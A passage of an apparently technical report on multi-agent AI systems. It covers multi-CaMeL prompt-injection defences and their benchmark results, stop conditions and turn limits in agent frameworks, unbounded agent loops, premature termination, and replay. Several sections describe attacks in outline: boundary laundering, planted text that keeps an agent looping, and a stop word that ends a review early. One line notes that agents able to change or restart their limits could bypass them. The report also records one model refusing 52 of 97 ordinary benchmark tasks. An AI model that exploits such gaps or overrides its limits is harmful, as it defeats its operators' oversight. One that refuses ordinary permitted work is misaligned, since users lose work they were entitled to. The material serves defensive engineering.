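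Untrusted data can still affect which prewritten instruction an agent receives. For example, a planning model might write a program that checks whether a problem has been reported as solved, then instructs one agent to close the support ticket if it has, or another to call an engineer if it hasn't. A false report could cause the ticket to be closed, but it couldn't change the text of either instruction.

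Multi-CaMeL's current implementation inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which may treat a value as trusted even when it depends indirectly on untrusted data. Suppose a program sets `urgent = "no"` and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted report mentions a fire. If the report doesn't mention one, `urgent` stays "no" and the interpreter may still treat it as trusted, so it could get into `message`.

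### Attacks prevented and tasks lost

To test the defences, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. The tasks involve office work, banking, Slack and travel. In each area, the researchers divided the tools among two to four agents and added an orchestrator. They tested each model on 949 combinations of task and attack in each configuration. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

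| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Almost all the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, even with no defence in place. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it is immune, because in a large competition where attackers adapted to their targets, they succeeded against every frontier model tested.

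With CaMeL on each agent, about nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, compared with none under multi-CaMeL. All the successful attacks involved boundary laundering, which supports the theory's account of how per-agent CaMeL fails. The results are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail in real use, because the benchmark adapts its tasks and attack goals from a single-agent test, and attackers who aimed at the boundary between agents might succeed more often.

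The defences also made systems fail at ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates industrial maintenance tasks to four agents. They excluded 29 impossible tasks from AssetOpsBench, which left 112. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
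|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either defence.

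Most of the drop in task completion comes from using CaMeL at all. On average, CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by 23.5 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo and 21.6 on AssetOpsBench. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 8.7 and 3.2 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop modest, which is fair for Claude Fable 5 but less so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost another 15.5 points on MultiAgentDojo. Stronger models generally lost less, though GPT-5.5's completion rate on MultiAgentDojo was still 20.6 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with no defence.

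Many of these failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any results. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the program couldn't add one. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one instead. The parent's program then continued with the wrong data.

A task can also count as completed when its result is poor. In one MultiAgentDojo task, a user wants to send two people feedback on their websites. In a published multi-CaMeL run, Gemini 2.5 Pro's planning model, which couldn't see the websites, wrote compliments about their design and content into its program. The system sent both compliments, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

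The loss of ability also makes the security results harder to interpret, because a system that fails before it passes any data to another agent can't launder that data. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 7.2% of ordinary MultiAgentDojo tasks with multi-CaMeL, so the fact that no attacks on it succeeded is weak evidence of protection. The design of multi-CaMeL is stronger evidence, provided the interpreter enforces the separation correctly.

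### Conversations that don't form a tree

The guarantee covers only systems in which agents form a tree and call each other as tools, so it excludes group chats, where agents share one transcript, and loops such as the one between the writer and the reviewer. A reviewer's feedback is meant to influence the writer's next step, but it may depend on a web page the reviewer has read. The writer's planning model can't use the feedback to change its plan if it arrives through the data channel, but sending it through the instruction channel lets the web page influence that plan.

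Peters-Gill and colleagues think their method could extend to graphs without loops in which an agent has several parents. Each parent would start a fresh conversation with the agent, so untrusted data from one call couldn't enter the instructions for the next. They leave loops, shared memory and direct conversations between equal agents to future work.

In *APPA* (2026), software labels a conversation according to the data that has entered it. Under a simple version of this rule, an agent that reads one untrusted page can lose permission for later actions, even ones unrelated to the page. APPA lets the agent start a temporary branch that reads the page and returns an answer in a fixed format, while the main conversation keeps its original label.

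Peters-Gill and colleagues used no security policies in any of their tests, because the choice of policies would have been arbitrary and a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to prove their point. The results therefore don't show how well multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker from changing the recipient of a permitted email, or how many legitimate emails a policy against this would block. Policies also depend on information that has to survive each step. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of an email address taken from an untrusted invoice. One control labels the address as untrusted and another decides whether to release the email, but the label has no effect if it is lost between them.

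## What a stop condition is and when it is checked

Stop conditions are tests that end or pause a run. They are meant to keep an agent from wasting money or spoiling good work by running too long, which can happen even when it uses only its permitted tools.

Microsoft's *Termination* describes a stop condition in AutoGen as an object that the team calls repeatedly during a run, each time passing it the messages and events since the last call. The object returns a stop message to end the run or `None` to continue it.

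The formal model's `stop` takes the whole transcript as input. AutoGen's conditions get only the new part, so they have to keep their own record, such as the number of messages so far. Most of them give the same result as a test on the whole transcript would. Conditions that depend on a clock or a stop button don't, because neither appears in the transcript, so two runs with identical messages can stop at different points.

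AutoGen has eleven built-in conditions:

| What decides | Condition | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| The model's words | `TextMentionTermination` | A message contains a given text |
| The type or sender of a message | `StopMessageTermination` | An agent sends a stop message |
| | `TextMessageTermination` | An agent sends an ordinary text message |
| | `SourceMatchTermination` | A particular agent responds |
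| A tool result | `FunctionCallTermination` | A function with a given name has run |
| A handoff | `HandoffTermination` | An agent hands off to a given target, such as the user |
| A count | `MaxMessageTermination` | The run contains a given number of messages |
| A clock | `TimeoutTermination` | A given number of seconds has passed |
| A token total | `TokenUsageTermination` | The agents have used a given number of tokens |
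| An outside signal | `ExternalTermination` | The application calls `set()`, for example because a user pressed a stop button |
| Custom code | `FunctionalTermination` | The developer's function returns true |

A stop condition can limit the number of messages, the elapsed time or the tokens used, but each limit measures something narrower than its name suggests. By default, the message count leaves out tool requests and results, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*. An agent that makes 50 tool calls in one response could therefore add only one message to the count. The token limit works only if the agents report their token use.

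### A poem about Paris

Microsoft demonstrates stop conditions with two agents that take turns on a haiku about the weather in Paris. One agent writes the poem. The other, a critic, has instructions to comment on every message and to respond with "APPROVE" once the writer has addressed the feedback. In the first run, the only stop condition is a limit of three messages.

The task counts as the first message, the poem is the second and the critic's feedback is the third, so the run ends before the writer can answer. Microsoft then starts a second run without a new task, and the agents continue where they left off. The writer sends a revised poem and the critic writes APPROVE, but the chat goes on because the software is only counting messages. The writer uses the third message to thank the critic.

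Both runs return the same stop reason, a maximum of three messages, but the first left an objection unanswered and the second ended with an approved poem. An application that reads only the stop reason can't distinguish the two outcomes.

For a third run, Microsoft combined a limit of ten messages with a test for the word "APPROVE", so that either could end the chat. The critic approved the first draft, and the run stopped at once.

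The critic's approval doesn't verify the poem, though. In the first run, the critic objected that "Gentle rain whispers" has four syllables. It has five (gen-tle-rain-whis-pers), so the poem was already correct. The writer replaced the line anyway, and the critic praised the revision for following the pattern. The model was GPT-4o, and a newer one would probably count better, but the approval word meets the stop condition whether or not the critic's judgement is right. Code with a pronunciation dictionary could have checked the syllables.

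The stop word can also appear in a message that was not meant to end the run. `TextMentionTermination` searches all participants' messages, including the task, unless the developer restricts it to particular agents. If the task is "Keep revising until the critic says APPROVE", the run would end before the critic had approved anything. Restricting the search to the critic solves this, but a refusal that contains the word would still match, as with GraphFlow's text conditions.

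In another version of the poem example, the critic has a tool called `approve`, and the run ends after that tool executes. Only an agent with the tool can trigger this condition, so a quotation can't end the run. The developer controls which agents may end it by choosing which ones get the tool.

### AND, OR and reset

AutoGen combines conditions with `|` for OR and `&` for AND. Suppose the critic first approves at message *a* and the limit is *n* messages. If each response adds one message, the run ends at

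- message min(*a*, *n*) with OR;
- message max(*a*, *n*) with AND.

Suppose a run has two stop conditions, the critic's approval and a limit of ten messages. If the critic never approves, the run ends at message ten when the conditions are joined with OR, and never ends when they are joined with AND. Joining a limit to another condition with AND turns the limit into a minimum length, because the run can't stop before reaching it.

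The AND version can also end at a bad moment. A condition that has held once counts as met until its next reset. If the critic approves at message three and raises a new objection at message nine, the run still ends at message ten. AND is useful for requiring two kinds of evidence, such as a reviewer's approval and a passed test, but the bound has to stay outside it:

```python
stop = (approved & tests_passed) | message_limit
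```

AutoGen resets all conditions automatically after each run, so a limit applies to one run, not the whole conversation. The first two poem runs together produced six messages under a limit of three. An application that restarts a team until it gets an approval needs its own limit on restarts. Each limit in Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* likewise covers a single call to the agent.

### The test comes after the action

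In AutoGen's group chats, the team checks the stop condition once after each agent's whole response, even if the response contains several messages. When the critic used its `approve` tool, its model requested the call, the software ran the function, and the result became the critic's reply. The team checked the condition only after that reply, and then ended the run.

The order didn't matter there, because `approve` does nothing. But the same kind of condition on a function called `send_payment` would stop the run just after the payment was sent. A stop condition can prevent the next action but not the one that triggers it, so it can't replace a tool permission, which software checks after a tool is requested and before it runs.

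Time limits, token limits and stop buttons take effect late for the same reason. A timeout of 60 seconds won't interrupt a response that takes ten minutes, and after someone presses a stop button, the current agent still finishes its response. In the first poem run, the writer used 49 tokens and the critic 190, so a limit of 200 tokens would have ended the run at 239.

Token limits in Strands Agents are "soft" because one long response can exceed them. The framework checks all its limits at the start of each pass through the agent's loop, so any tools the model has already requested run before the check. Every tool call in the history therefore has a result, which lets the application continue from that history later.

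Developers need a time limit on the tool itself to interrupt a tool that hangs. The OpenAI Agents SDK offers such a limit and can raise an error when a tool exceeds it.

### Completion, pause, cancellation and failure

A run can stop in four different ways, and the application should respond differently to each:

- *Completion*: the test that the developer chose as a sign of finished work holds, such as the critic's approval.
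- *Pause*: the run needs something from outside, such as a person's decision, and should continue from the same state afterwards.
- *Cancellation*: a person or another program ends the run, whether or not the work is finished.
- *Failure*: an error occurs, or the run reaches a limit before the work is finished.

OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the Agents SDK, counts turn limits and tool errors as failures and approval requests as expected pauses. It advises developers to resume a paused run from its saved state instead of starting a new turn, which would disrupt the turn count and the history. An application that cancels a response partway can also resume that turn later.

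Software can't always recognise which of the four has occurred. AG2's *Ending a chat* lists seven ways for a chat to end. One is a person typing "exit", which is clearly a cancellation. Another is a group chat having no next agent. This may mean that the work is done or that no condition matched, as in the GraphFlow example with "CONTINUE" and "STOP".

An application can also present a failure as an answer. With the OpenAI Agents SDK, developers can register a function that supplies a final output when a run reaches its turn limit. In an example from the Python version of OpenAI's *Running agents*, this output tells the user that the agent couldn't finish and asks for a narrower request. A person will understand that message, but a program built to store the agent's report may store the message as the report, so the application should record the run's status separately from the text.

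### A stop between two linked writes

Stopping is often most harmful partway through an action that has several steps. Suppose an agent has to move $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B, which holds $200. One tool call subtracts the money from A and another adds it to B. If the agent makes the calls in separate turns and a turn limit ends the run between them, A holds $400 and B still holds $200, so $100 is missing from the records.

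Putting both writes into one step of a graph doesn't necessarily help. LangGraph also works in supersteps and saves its state only between them. If a node subtracts the money and then pauses for approval, it restarts from the beginning when the run resumes and subtracts another $100 before adding anything, leaving $300 in each account. LangChain's *Graph API overview* warns about this and recommends making repeated actions harmless, for example by giving the transfer an identifier that the receiving system accepts only once.

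It is better here to have a single tool make both changes in a *database transaction*, which the database carries out completely or not at all. A stop condition, a cancellation or a crash then can't leave the transfer half done. Such a transaction isn't available when the two changes are in different companies' systems, such as an airline's and a hotel's.

### Who may end a run

A stop that is meant to keep a run safe must not depend on the model's own words. The argument has three premises:

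1. A safety stop has to work when a model is behaving wrongly, for example because it is stuck in a loop or following an instruction planted in a web page.
2. A condition on the model's words holds only if a model writes those words.
3. Whatever makes the model behave wrongly may also keep it from writing them. A model in a loop may not notice that it is making no progress, and planted text can tell it to keep going.

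A stop condition that relies only on the model's words can therefore fail in the cases it is meant for. The third premise affects how often this happens. Suppose a model gets stuck in one run out of 100 and omits its stop word equally often. The two faults coincide in one run out of 10,000 if they are independent, but in one run out of 100 if getting stuck causes the omission.

A second model could monitor the run and stop it. That weakens the third premise, since a model that isn't doing the work may detect a loop more easily. But the second model receives the same planted text and may make the same mistakes if it is a copy of the first, so it is useful alongside a fixed limit but can't reliably replace one.

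A model can often detect that the work is finished long before a limit applies, and stopping then saves money. Developers can therefore still let a model's output end a run early, as long as it can't delay the limit. Combining the two conditions with OR does this. In an Agent Framework example with a model as orchestrator, Microsoft tells the model to finish once both agents have contributed and adds a limit of four replies in code, "just in case".

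An early stop can also cause harm if the application treats it as an approval. For example, a web page containing the word "APPROVE" might end a run before the reviewer has responded. The application should therefore publish the text only if the reviewer approved it, whatever ended the run. Agents must also be unable to bypass the limit. An agent that can run any command on the computer hosting the framework might change the limit or restart the program.

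### When a limit interrupts good work

The usual objection to fixed limits is that they ignore progress. The first poem run stopped just before the writer could answer, and a step count doesn't show whether a program is one step from finishing a long repair or will never finish. LangChain acknowledges that a complex graph may reach LangGraph's default limit even when nothing is wrong, and suggests raising the limit, giving 1,000 steps as an example. Stopping at the limit can also lose partial results. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported that the error raised at the limit left the caller without the partial response.

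Part of this loss is avoidable. When a run reaches a limit, it can pause so that a person can decide whether to continue, as in AutoGen 0.2's `TERMINATE` mode. If nobody is there to answer, the run waits without making model calls. An agent can also stop at a safe point before the limit. In LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, the graph tracks how many steps remain, and code uses that number to end the run and return the results instead of raising an error. The same method could keep an agent from starting a two-part transfer with one step left.

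If a run stops halfway, the application may be able to undo the finished part, for example by cancelling the flight if the hotel was not booked. It cannot undo an email that the recipient has read, so irreversible actions like this should come last or require approval.

With these measures, the objection is mainly a reason to use two limits. A run could pause for a person after 20 turns and end after 60 regardless. The lower limit can be strict because an unnecessary pause does little harm. The upper limit is still necessary because the person may keep pressing "continue" without looking.

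### Default limits

Frameworks differ in whether a run has a limit when the developer doesn't set one:

| Framework | A run normally ends when | Default limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, group chat | The termination condition holds or the orchestrator finishes | None stated in the documentation | The workflow returns the conversation |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | No node is active and no messages are waiting | 25 supersteps | `GraphRecursionError` |
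| OpenAI Agents SDK (Python) | The model writes a final output without a tool call | 10 turns in version 0.6.0 | `MaxTurnsExceeded`, or the developer's substitute output |

Group chat in Agent Framework has been stable in Python and .NET since July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). One of Microsoft's Python examples sets no termination condition or maximum number of rounds. Two others set a limit of four, but one counts every message, including the task, and so allows three replies, while the other counts only the agents' replies. Microsoft warns that a custom orchestrator ignores the maximum number of rounds and the termination condition set in the group chat builder. A developer who replaces the orchestrator and doesn't set them again may lose the limit without noticing.

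LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* also gives 25 as LangGraph's default for Python. It describes a constant that sets the minimum recursion limit. Software that uses this constant rejects any lower limit, on the grounds that it would break valid runs, and uses another setting or the default instead. Someone who chose ten steps to control costs would get a higher limit than intended.

OpenAI's *Runner* names the constant that sets the SDK's default turn limit but doesn't give its value, which Tessl, a third-party documentation site, lists as ten. A turn is one model call plus any tool calls that follow, so ten turns allow nine rounds of tool use and a final answer. In LangGraph, an agent with one node for the model and one for its tools needs two supersteps per round, so the default of 25 supersteps allows about 12 rounds. The two defaults therefore give a simple agent a similar number of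 rounds. But if a LangGraph graph runs ten workers in parallel, one superstep can include ten model calls, so the graph can make far more model calls than the SDK's ten turns allow.

Neither default directly limits spending or running time. A turn can contain a brief question or a tool call that runs for hours. Developers have to set these limits themselves, and many programs lack adequate ones.

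## Conversations that run on and conversations that end too early

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for missing limits. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a structural failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. Costly actions include model calls, tool calls and runs of other agents. State grows when, for example, each pass through the loop adds messages to the history.

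"Infinite" here means that the code can run forever, not that every run does. A program with this fault may finish normally a thousand times before a run in which the model keeps requesting the same tool and nothing stops it.

### Useful repetition

Agents often need to repeat steps. In an example from *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a coding agent writes a fix, runs the tests, tries a different fix and tests again. The second attempt can draw on the first test results, but nothing limits how many fixes the agent may try. With a limit of five, this would no longer be an infinite agentic loop.

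A loop with a limit can still be useless. An agent that repeats a failing search 20 times before reaching its limit has wasted 19 searches, but it doesn't meet Hou and colleagues' definition. They exclude cases where only the meaning of the messages shows the lack of progress, because a program can't detect that from the code.

An attacker can exploit a missing limit without changing any code. For example, they might send a document that causes an error each time the agent reads it, so the agent keeps retrying. If each retry also opens a support ticket or writes to a database, those actions repeat too.

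### Bound coverage

A limit keeps a conversation from running on only if it applies to the loop that is repeating. Suppose an evaluator calls a writing agent, judges the text and calls the agent again if the text isn't good enough. If the developer limits the writing agent to ten turns per call, each call ends, but the evaluator can keep making new ones forever. If the developer also limits the evaluator to five calls, the writing agent takes at most 5 × 10 = 50 turns.

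A single count that continues across all the calls, like Concordat's shared budget, would work as well.

An exit isn't a bound if a model decides whether to take it. One of the failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed is in the open-source project bisheng, in code that connects to models from the company Moonshot. In outline:

```python
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
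    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for call in result.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(result.message)
            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return result
```

After a request for a web search, the code adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. The outer loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing limits how long that takes. The `break` exits only the inner `for` loop. If the model requests a different tool first, the outer loop sends it the same messages again. A maximum number of tool calls or a timeout in this function would fix the problem.

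### How the analyser finds loops

Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan, which examines Python code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. *Common representation.* IAL-Scan translates each project into facts that don't depend on the framework: what controls repetition, which calls are costly, what adds to the state, where a loop can exit and which limits apply. An ordinary `while` loop and a cycle of LangGraph edges then have the same form.
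2. *Dependence graph.* It connects these facts in a graph. The nodes include loops, model calls and additions to the history. The edges show how one leads to another, for example through a function call, a tool call, a handoff or a retry.
3. *Search for cycles.* It looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It ignores exits at this stage, because they affect whether a loop stops, not whether it can repeat. It then discards cycles that no agent can enter or that do nothing costly, along with harmless ones such as reading a list page by page.
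4. *Check of bounds.* For each remaining cycle, it determines what controls whether the loop continues, such as a fixed rule, a model's output or a tool's result. It then checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path. In bisheng, the only exit depends on the model's output, so it doesn't count.

These steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then reviewed them and could only remove candidates. This left 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them as failures, in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits that were hard to find in the code, such as a default of three iterations for a supervising agent.

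| Failure | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn bound | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart processing, without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Of the 68 failures, LangGraph accounts for 23, in 16 projects, and AutoGen AgentChat for 22, in 15 projects. The AgentChat label apparently includes AutoGen 0.2, because the analyser looks for `GroupChat` and `initiate_chat`. All 68 lacked a strong bound, and in 26 the researchers also identified model-controlled termination as a cause.

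A framework's default limit may not cover a loop the developer wrote by hand. In NVIDIA's AI virtual assistant, a function calls the model again whenever the reply is empty or malformed, and adds the message "Respond with a real output" each time. If a function like this is a node in a LangGraph graph, all its repetitions fall within one superstep, so the default limit of 25 supersteps doesn't stop it.

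### Why the count is not a prevalence estimate

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but this doesn't mean that 99.3% of agent programs are safe. The collection contains only public Python projects on GitHub that have at least one star and use one of eight frameworks. Each project also counts equally, whether it is a popular service or an abandoned experiment.

IAL-Scan also misses some failures. Hou and colleagues compared it with a coding agent and with a model that read the files one by one. Checking the extra alerts from these two methods revealed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. But they ran the comparison only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found candidates, so it doesn't cover failures missed in the other 6,285. The review by GPT-5.5 also varied between runs, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

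The count also covers faults in code, not runs that got stuck. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from real deployments, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. The catalogue confirms that the problem occurs in practice, but not what share of runs go wrong.

### What a long run costs

When every turn resends the whole history, each turn costs more than the one before. If every message has *m* tokens, turn *t* resends *t* − 1 messages, so a run of *n* turns resends

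*m* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens.

If each message is 500 tokens, a 10-turn conversation resends 22,500 tokens of earlier messages, and a 100-turn conversation resends 2,475,000, which is 110 times as many. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the cost of resending them rises from about 5 cents to $4.95.

Caching lowers these figures, but cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and everything except the newest message is cached. Then 10 turns cost as much as 6,300 uncached tokens, and 100 turns cost as much as 292,050, or about 46 times as much.

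A growing history will eventually exceed the model's context window, the largest input it can take, and the resulting error may end the run. With a window of 200,000 tokens, this would happen after about 400 turns. By then the run would have resent 39.9 million tokens, which would cost about $80 without caching. A retry loop that sends the same short request each time would not reach this limit.

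### When the signal comes too soon

A run can also stop before the work is done, often because of the same kind of signal. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks decide whether an agent should continue. Several act on a signal from the model, such as an agreed phrase or a reply without tool calls. If the model mistimes the signal, the run either wastes money by continuing too long or stops early and leaves the user with unfinished work.

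*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines both errors. A *termination miss* occurs when an agent has produced its final answer but continues to reason or call tools. *Premature termination* occurs when an agent stops before its output meets the requirements in the conversation. Premature termination is usually harder to detect because it requires knowing what a finished task looks like, whereas detecting a termination miss mainly requires looking at what came after the answer.

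*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure that includes both kinds of error, as well as weak verification and agents that disobey their roles. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, an analysis of more than 200 transcripts from seven frameworks put 41.77% of failures under specification, 36.94% under misalignment between agents and 21.30% under verification. Because these add up to 100%, they are shares of the failures found and don't show how often a multi-agent run fails.

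The transcripts in this analysis also date from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may have changed as models improved. The categories are still useful for choosing a remedy. Better verification could catch a bad result whatever its cause, but most of the failures arose in other parts of the process, and a final check can't repair those by itself.

### Agreement as a stop condition

Agents can stop too early because they agree with each other. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Typically, three, five or seven agents answered independently, read each other's answers and revised their own. Most debates outside programming ended when all the agents agreed or after five rounds, so agreement served as a stop condition. The agents used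 open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters.

Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those took more than one round. Pitre and colleagues used language models to label the errors in these 3,211 debates. A debate could have several errors:

- *Premature consensus*, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer, occurred in 59.6%.
- In 62.1%, agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction or another interpretation had appeared.
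- In 15.4%, agents ignored a useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning.

Successful debates had some of the same problems. In a sample of 500, premature consensus occurred in 20% and persistent wrong interpretations in 8%, compared with 71% and 60% of failed debates on the same sets of questions. The real gaps are probably smaller, because the instructions for labelling failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, whereas those for successful debates didn't state the outcome.

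More discussion helped in the finance debates and hurt in the ethics debates. In finance, a wrong initial majority gave way to a right final answer 12.8% of the time, and a right initial majority gave way to a wrong final answer 2.0% of the time. In ethics, the figures were 3.3% and 12.3%, so the agents would have done better to stop after the first round and take the majority's answer.

Adding agents didn't solve the problem either. As groups grew from three to seven agents, the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. Letting agents retrieve relevant text helped more, lowering the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

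These results come from debates in which agents mainly exchange answers and reasons. They may not apply to agents that write software together or share files, and stronger models might defend a correct minority answer better.

### Checking for progress

Software can stop a stuck run before it reaches its turn limit by checking whether anything is changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the last three outputs or file states, or counting how many times in a row the same error occurs. It recommends doing this as well as setting a hard limit, typically 20 to 50 steps, and a budget for tokens, time or money.

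*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept calling the same tool with the same arguments, for example to read a file that didn't exist. The existing iteration limits were too coarse to catch this, so the developers added a check that detects the loop within three repetitions and offers a choice between allowing the action once more and breaking the loop.

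A check for identical calls can miss a loop whose details change. In the failed attempt to build Doom described earlier, the build agent kept changing settings, so its calls would have differed each time. Counting repeated errors might have caught the loop. Checking for identical calls can also stop useful work, because an agent waiting for a long job may have good reason to make the same status request every minute.

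*AgentLoop* (2026) proposes checking a run against its purpose by assessing whether the answer is complete, what evidence is missing and whether another round is likely to add much. This could detect a loop in which the wording changes but the agent finds no new information. It could also stop a run just before a breakthrough, since the benefit of the next step is hard to predict.

Pitre and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, one round ahead, whether premature consensus would begin in a debate. It used the agents' answers and stated confidence but not the text of their messages. The classifier was right in about 66% of debates, compared with about 56% for never giving a warning. They suggest checking the evidence after a warning, but they didn't test whether this improves the answers.

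### Checking for completion

A simple way to prevent early endings is to check the agent's task list when it says it has finished. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gets reminders if it tries to finish while tasks are still open. This check catches forgotten tasks, but not tasks the agent has wrongly marked as done.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a stricter rule, under which software accepts an answer only if it can reconstruct every required value from recorded tool results. Suppose an agent has to calculate how much a shop's sales rose from March to April. The requirements, which the agent can't change, specify the value needed and the permitted calculation. The agent submits its answer and identifies the two sales figures it used. The software checks that both tool calls succeeded and that the figures are for the right shop and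 months, then does the subtraction itself. If any check fails, the run continues.

Liu compared this rule with an existing controller in which a critic decides when work is finished, and with a language model that judges the full record of the run. Liu tested each method on 66 runs that started with incomplete work and 66 that started with everything needed for a correct answer.

| Result | Critic-based controller | Model that reads the full record | Liu's rule |
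|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete runs ended with an unsupported answer | 40 of 66 | 18 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Ready runs wrongly continued | 0 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Runs completed with a supported answer | 92 of 132 | 64 of 132 | 97 of 132 |

The model that read the full record accepted some unsupported answers, though fewer than the controller, and failed to stop in almost a third of the runs that were ready to end.

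Liu's rule prevented all the unsupported endings, but it didn't turn most of them into good answers. Both the rule and the controller completed all 66 ready runs. Of the incomplete runs, 31 reached a supported answer under the rule and 26 under the controller. The other 35 incomplete runs under Liu's rule ended without an accepted answer. That is still an improvement, because an application can pass an unfinished run to a person but might act on a wrong answer. The rule used an average of 0.9 more decision turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller.

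The rule checks for the same support that the experiment uses to define a good ending, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The tasks were also small and artificial, and each had an answer that software could recompute. Nobody could write equally exact requirements for a good poem or a persuasive report. If the sales database is wrong, the rule will accept a wrong answer that the data fully supports.

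### Balancing the two errors

A check that prevents early endings can create an infinite loop, because each rejected answer sends the run back for another attempt, as happened with the evaluator and the writing agent. Liu avoided this by allowing only four decisions and three additional tool calls per run. Hou and colleagues found that unbounded loops often arise when a validator or parser rejects a result and sends the run back to the model. A developer who adds a completion check therefore also has to limit how many answers the check can reject.

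Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. In Pitre and colleagues' finance debates, discussion after the first round added a net 10.8 correct answers per 100 debates, compared with using the initial majority answer. If a wrong answer costs $5, that discussion is worth up to 54 cents per debate. In the ethics debates, discussion made the answers worse on balance, so it would have been better to stop after the first round.

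With a hard bound, the developer knows in advance the most a run can cost. The harm from stopping too early has no such limit, because it depends on how the unfinished result is used. For a draft that a person will read anyway, a turn limit and a check for repeated calls may be enough. If the result triggers a payment, verification is worth a few thousand extra tokens.

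## Recording, resuming and replaying a conversation

A run can crash halfway, or finish with a wrong answer that someone has to explain afterwards. What people can do about either depends on what the software saved during the run. Developers use the word "replay" for four different things:

- *Reading a log*: someone looks through the transcript of a past run.
- *Resuming*: software loads a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the run, and continues from there with new model and tool calls.
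- *Replaying* in the strict sense: software runs the program again but supplies the recorded model outputs and tool results instead of requesting new ones.
- *Rerunning*: software starts the same specification afresh from the task message.

In the prime-number run, the first script failed because of a misspelled variable, which the log shows. If the process had crashed right after the error, resuming would call the model for a new correction. Replaying the completed run would return both recorded scripts and the recorded output, 1229, without calling the model. In a rerun, the model might write a correct script on the first attempt, so the error someone wanted to study wouldn't occur.

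*NovaFabric* (2026) calls the term "replay" "overloaded" and separates running a live model again from reconstructing a run from stored responses. LangGraph's documentation shows how easily the two are confused. LangChain's older guide, *Time Travel*, describes replaying as reproducing an agent's past actions, but its current guide, *Use time travel*, warns that replaying makes model calls and API requests again. Someone who replays a LangGraph run to find out why it paid a refund could therefore pay another one. This report calls that kind of replay resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

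Each operation needs different records:

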